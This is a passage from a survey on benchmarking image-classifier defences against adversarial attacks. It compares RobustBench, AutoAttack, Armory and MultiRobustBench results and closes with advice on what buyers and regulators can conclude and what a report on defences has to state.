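RSE beats TRADES by 13 points under NES but trails it by 33 under white-box BIM (author's arithmetic). The researchers attribute RSE's strength against query attacks to its random outputs, which mislead an attacker estimating a gradient. But RSE falls below TRADES under NATTACK, which is also a query attack, so describing an attack only as black-box is not enough to determine which defence ranks higher. ADP ties with standard adversarial training under FGSM and falls far behind it under BIM.

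The transfer results probably understate the need for defences. The undefended network does as well as the adversarially trained one, but the researchers computed most of these attacks on the TRADES model, because attacks computed on weaker models rarely fool an adversarially trained network. Croce and colleagues found that attacks computed on a robust network transfer poorly to ordinary ones. An attack computed on another ordinary network might therefore have done much more damage to the undefended network.

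Croce and colleagues also criticise the study for leaving out some of the best defences and attacks, and for reporting higher robustness in a few cases than the original papers did. On the 2020 AutoAttack leaderboard, TRADES scores 53.08% and standard adversarial training 44.04%, each about four points lower than under BIM. But TRADES leads by similar margins in both tests, 8.5 points under BIM and 9.0 under AutoAttack (author's arithmetic). The two defences are so similar that BIM, the weaker attack, overestimated their robustness by about the same amount, which left the gap between them nearly unchanged. The errors could not be expected to cancel in this way for RSE or ADP.

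### Whether defences are fitted to the benchmark

Developers can overfit a defence to AutoAttack or to the test images by trying hundreds of settings and keeping the one that scores highest on the same 10,000 images.

RobustBench's admission rules and AutoAttack's built-in warning deal mainly with the first problem. *Auto-ART* reports a further automatic check, which recognised 11 of 12 setups known to mask gradients, though twelve cases are too few to establish how often it misses one. Adaptive attacks by outsiders are a stronger safeguard, but they depend on volunteers. Croce and colleagues criticise the earlier RobustML project for relying entirely on outside evaluations, which "do not occur often enough". A model's scores in the two columns match whether it has withstood many new attacks or nobody has tried one.

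MeanSparse would be a natural target for such an attempt because it reduces the number of active signals in a network, as did the k-winners-take-all defence, which turned out to mask gradients. The resemblance is only a reason to test MeanSparse, since the two methods may have little else in common and MeanSparse starts from networks that already have adversarial training.

The evidence on the second problem is better. Croce and colleagues tested models from the leaderboard on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of similar images, and on other variants of CIFAR-10. Models with higher robust accuracy on the original images generally had higher robust accuracy on the variants too. If repeated tuning on the test images had produced the ranking, this relationship should have been weaker. But they ran the test in the leaderboard's first years, and developers have had several more years to tune since.

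Attacks can also become fitted to defences. Researchers often test new attacks only on standard adversarial training and TRADES. On standard adversarial training, the best two attacks in the CIFAR-10 leaderboard differed by only 0.03 points. This suggests that the model's score is accurate, since years of effort have hardly changed it, but an attack perfected on one familiar model may work less well on a new one.

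### Small images and strong budgets

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* argues that the benchmark's perturbations of 8/255 are unrealistically strong because a simple detector can find them, and that results on small images don't carry over to larger ones.

One detector converts an image, or the network's internal response to it, into frequencies and looks for the traces an attack leaves. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the undefended classifier on every image. The version that uses only the image detected all of these attacks, but it missed 53% of those made with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.

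Based on the published scores, the same detector also flagged about 8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, it missed 11% of images altered by AutoAttack and flagged 34% of unaltered ones. At 64 by 64, it missed 4% and flagged 39% (author's arithmetic, assuming equal numbers of attacked and unaltered images). Because the lower miss rate on larger images came with more false alarms, it is weak evidence that attacks become easier to detect as image size increases. The version that reads the network's internal responses made almost no errors of either kind at either size.

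However, the attacks targeted the classifier but not the detector, so these results correspond to Armory's grey-box setting. The budget of 8/255 per pixel is also a maximum, so an attacker can make smaller changes, and DeepFool's results show that these can be enough to fool a classifier. A classifier that resists every change up to 8/255 also resists those too faint to detect.

The objection is stronger for defences that do badly. A method that works up to 2/255 and fails at 8/255 gets no credit on the leaderboard, though it might be enough for someone with a good detector. The researchers worry that such a strong benchmark could hold back practical methods like this. Publishing the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation budget would address this concern without making the test easier.

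The complaint about small images has become less serious since 2021. The ImageNet track had six models when Croce and colleagues described it, and Bunzel counts 30. Rankings also seem fairly stable between the two small-image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* gives positions on both for three methods, which keep the same order: 5th, 9th and 43rd on CIFAR-10, and 1st, 4th and 17th on CIFAR-100. However, three methods are very few, and neither dataset resembles satellite or street imagery.

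### From one threat model to another

Even a perfectly measured score applies only to the changes that the attacker was allowed to make. A model that resists every change allowed in one CIFAR-10 track won't necessarily resist those allowed in the other, because each track allows changes that the other forbids. The first track lets the attacker change all 3,072 colour values of an image by up to 8/255, which can produce a change of Euclidean size 1.74, more than three times the second track's limit of 0.5. The second track lets the attacker put the whole change into a single value, which can then change by about 16 times the first track's per-value limit (author's arithmetic).

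Some robustness carries over to attacks not used in training. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* found that models trained against changes limited per pixel also resisted changes limited by Euclidean distance fairly well. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested conditions much further from those used in training. They ran nine types of attack, including colour changes and slight spatial distortions, at 20 strengths each against 16 defended models, for a total of 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations.

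Their main score, the competitiveness ratio, compares a model's accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy that any model is known to reach under it:

CR = 100 × (model's accuracy)/(best accuracy)

Dividing a model's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy achieved against that attack allows for some attacks being harder to resist than others. In an invented example, a model scores 54% under per-pixel changes, where the best score is 60%, and 12% under spatial distortion, where the best is 48%. Its ratios are 90% and 25%, so its average is 57.5% and its worst case is 25%. Dai's team estimated the best accuracy using models trained against each attack, so a better training method would raise that estimate and lower the ratios of existing models.

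The team reports progress on average but no meaningful progress in the worst case, where all 16 models were less accurate than random guessing. Accuracy can fall below chance because an attacker steers the model away from the right answer, whereas a random guess is sometimes right. The result depends partly on how strong the team let the strongest attacks become, but it suggests that a ranking under one threat model is a poor guide to security in general.

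Dai and colleagues also separate defences by whether their developers knew all, some or none of the attacks in the test. A developer who prepares for faint changes and is then tested with a patch belongs to the last group. A defence trained on the test attacks can have the same score as one that wasn't, but only the second score is evidence of how a defence might handle new attacks. The paper's second measure, the stability constant, measures how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. For example, a model trained for a Euclidean limit of 0.50 shouldn't become much less accurate at 0.51.

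*Auto-ART* reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points across its ten CIFAR-10 models. This is presumably the accuracy they lose when an attacker can choose between norms. The number needs confirmation because the paper's list of models contains doubtful figures.

### One long ranking or many short ones

RobustBench ranks many models on one task. Armory covers many tasks, but most of its published results are for one baseline model and one or two simple defences. VCR-Bench is between the two, covering many video networks but few defences.

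A long ranking also encourages more thorough testing, because each entry gives attackers a reason to improve the shared attacks, and a weakness found in one model prompts someone to check the others. Armory's attacks have had less of this scrutiny, as the late replacement of the CARLA patch attack suggests, so scores in its scenarios may still fall considerably.

Armory's varied scenarios can reveal that a defence such as compression works only against some attacks or on some tasks. But they rarely show which defence is best, because each scenario includes so few defences.

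GARD could have supplied that comparison, because several teams built defences and a separate government evaluator tested them. There appears to be no public ranking of the teams' defences. The tables that come with Armory cover its own baseline models and defences, and the large recent comparisons of patch defences used other data, detectors and attacks. Outsiders therefore can't check whether any team met the programme's DFOM and DIBD targets, or whether the same defence did well in more than one scenario.

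### What a buyer or regulator may conclude

A score under attack is only an upper bound on robustness, so a low score is firmer evidence than a high one. A regulator could set a minimum robust accuracy and reject products below it, but passing the test wouldn't prove that a product is secure. A pass should carry a date and lapse when stronger attacks appear.

Croce and colleagues warn that a good result on their leaderboard doesn't guarantee safety in real use. They regard resistance to small changes to an input as necessary but not sufficient. It may not even be necessary for products that only have to withstand attacks that use stickers.

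How much accuracy a defence sacrifices depends on which model would otherwise be used. The leading defended CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% benign and 75.28% robust accuracy. The leaderboard's ordinary network has 94.78% benign and zero robust accuracy, so the defended model is more accurate overall once attackers alter about 1.5% of images. The threshold rises to about 7% against the best undefended model in Bunzel's data, which reaches 99.5%. On ImageNet, where the best undefended model reaches 91%, it is about 16%. These thresholds are the author's arithmetic and assume that undefended models get nothing right under attack. Bunzel compares a small loss of accuracy to an insurance premium, and the thresholds show how common attacks must be for the defence to make up for that loss. They treat all errors as equally serious, which would be wrong for a system that controls entry to a building.

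Robust accuracy averaged over all classes can mislead a buyer who cares about one of them. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varies greatly between classes, and that models trained against per-pixel changes do particularly badly on deer. A car manufacturer, for example, would want to know if a model had a similar weakness on pedestrians.

Adversarial training can also disturb other parts of a product. The robust models that Croce and colleagues examined were usually underconfident. Their calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary model. A simple correction removed much, but not all, of the difference. Many were also worse at detecting images that belonged to none of their classes. A company that replaces its classifier with a robust one and keeps its old confidence threshold could send far too many images for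 human review.

For these reasons, a buyer can use a public ranking to draw up a shortlist but needs to test the system itself before relying on that system. The test should use the buyer's own images and a threat model that fits the product, and someone other than the supplier should design the attacks. The AI red team planned under DARPA's SABER programme is a step towards this kind of testing. Such a team can look for the easiest way to attack one system, including ways that no benchmark covers, but its findings won't show how that system compares with others.

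### What a report has to state

Readers can check a comparison of defences only if the report gives:

- the threat model, including the exact budget, how the testers measured it, and whether the attacker knew about each defence
- the version of the test data, the number of inputs, and any selection from the full set
- the network and training data behind each score, with results for the same network without the defence
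- the attacks, their software versions and settings, and the score when an input counts as safe only if all of them fail
- benign accuracy, the denominator of any success rate, and an interval for each score
- results at several budgets, at least on either side of the main one
- who designed and ran the attacks, and whether anyone tuned the defence on the test data
- the date of any leaderboard used for comparison and the exact name of each model taken from it
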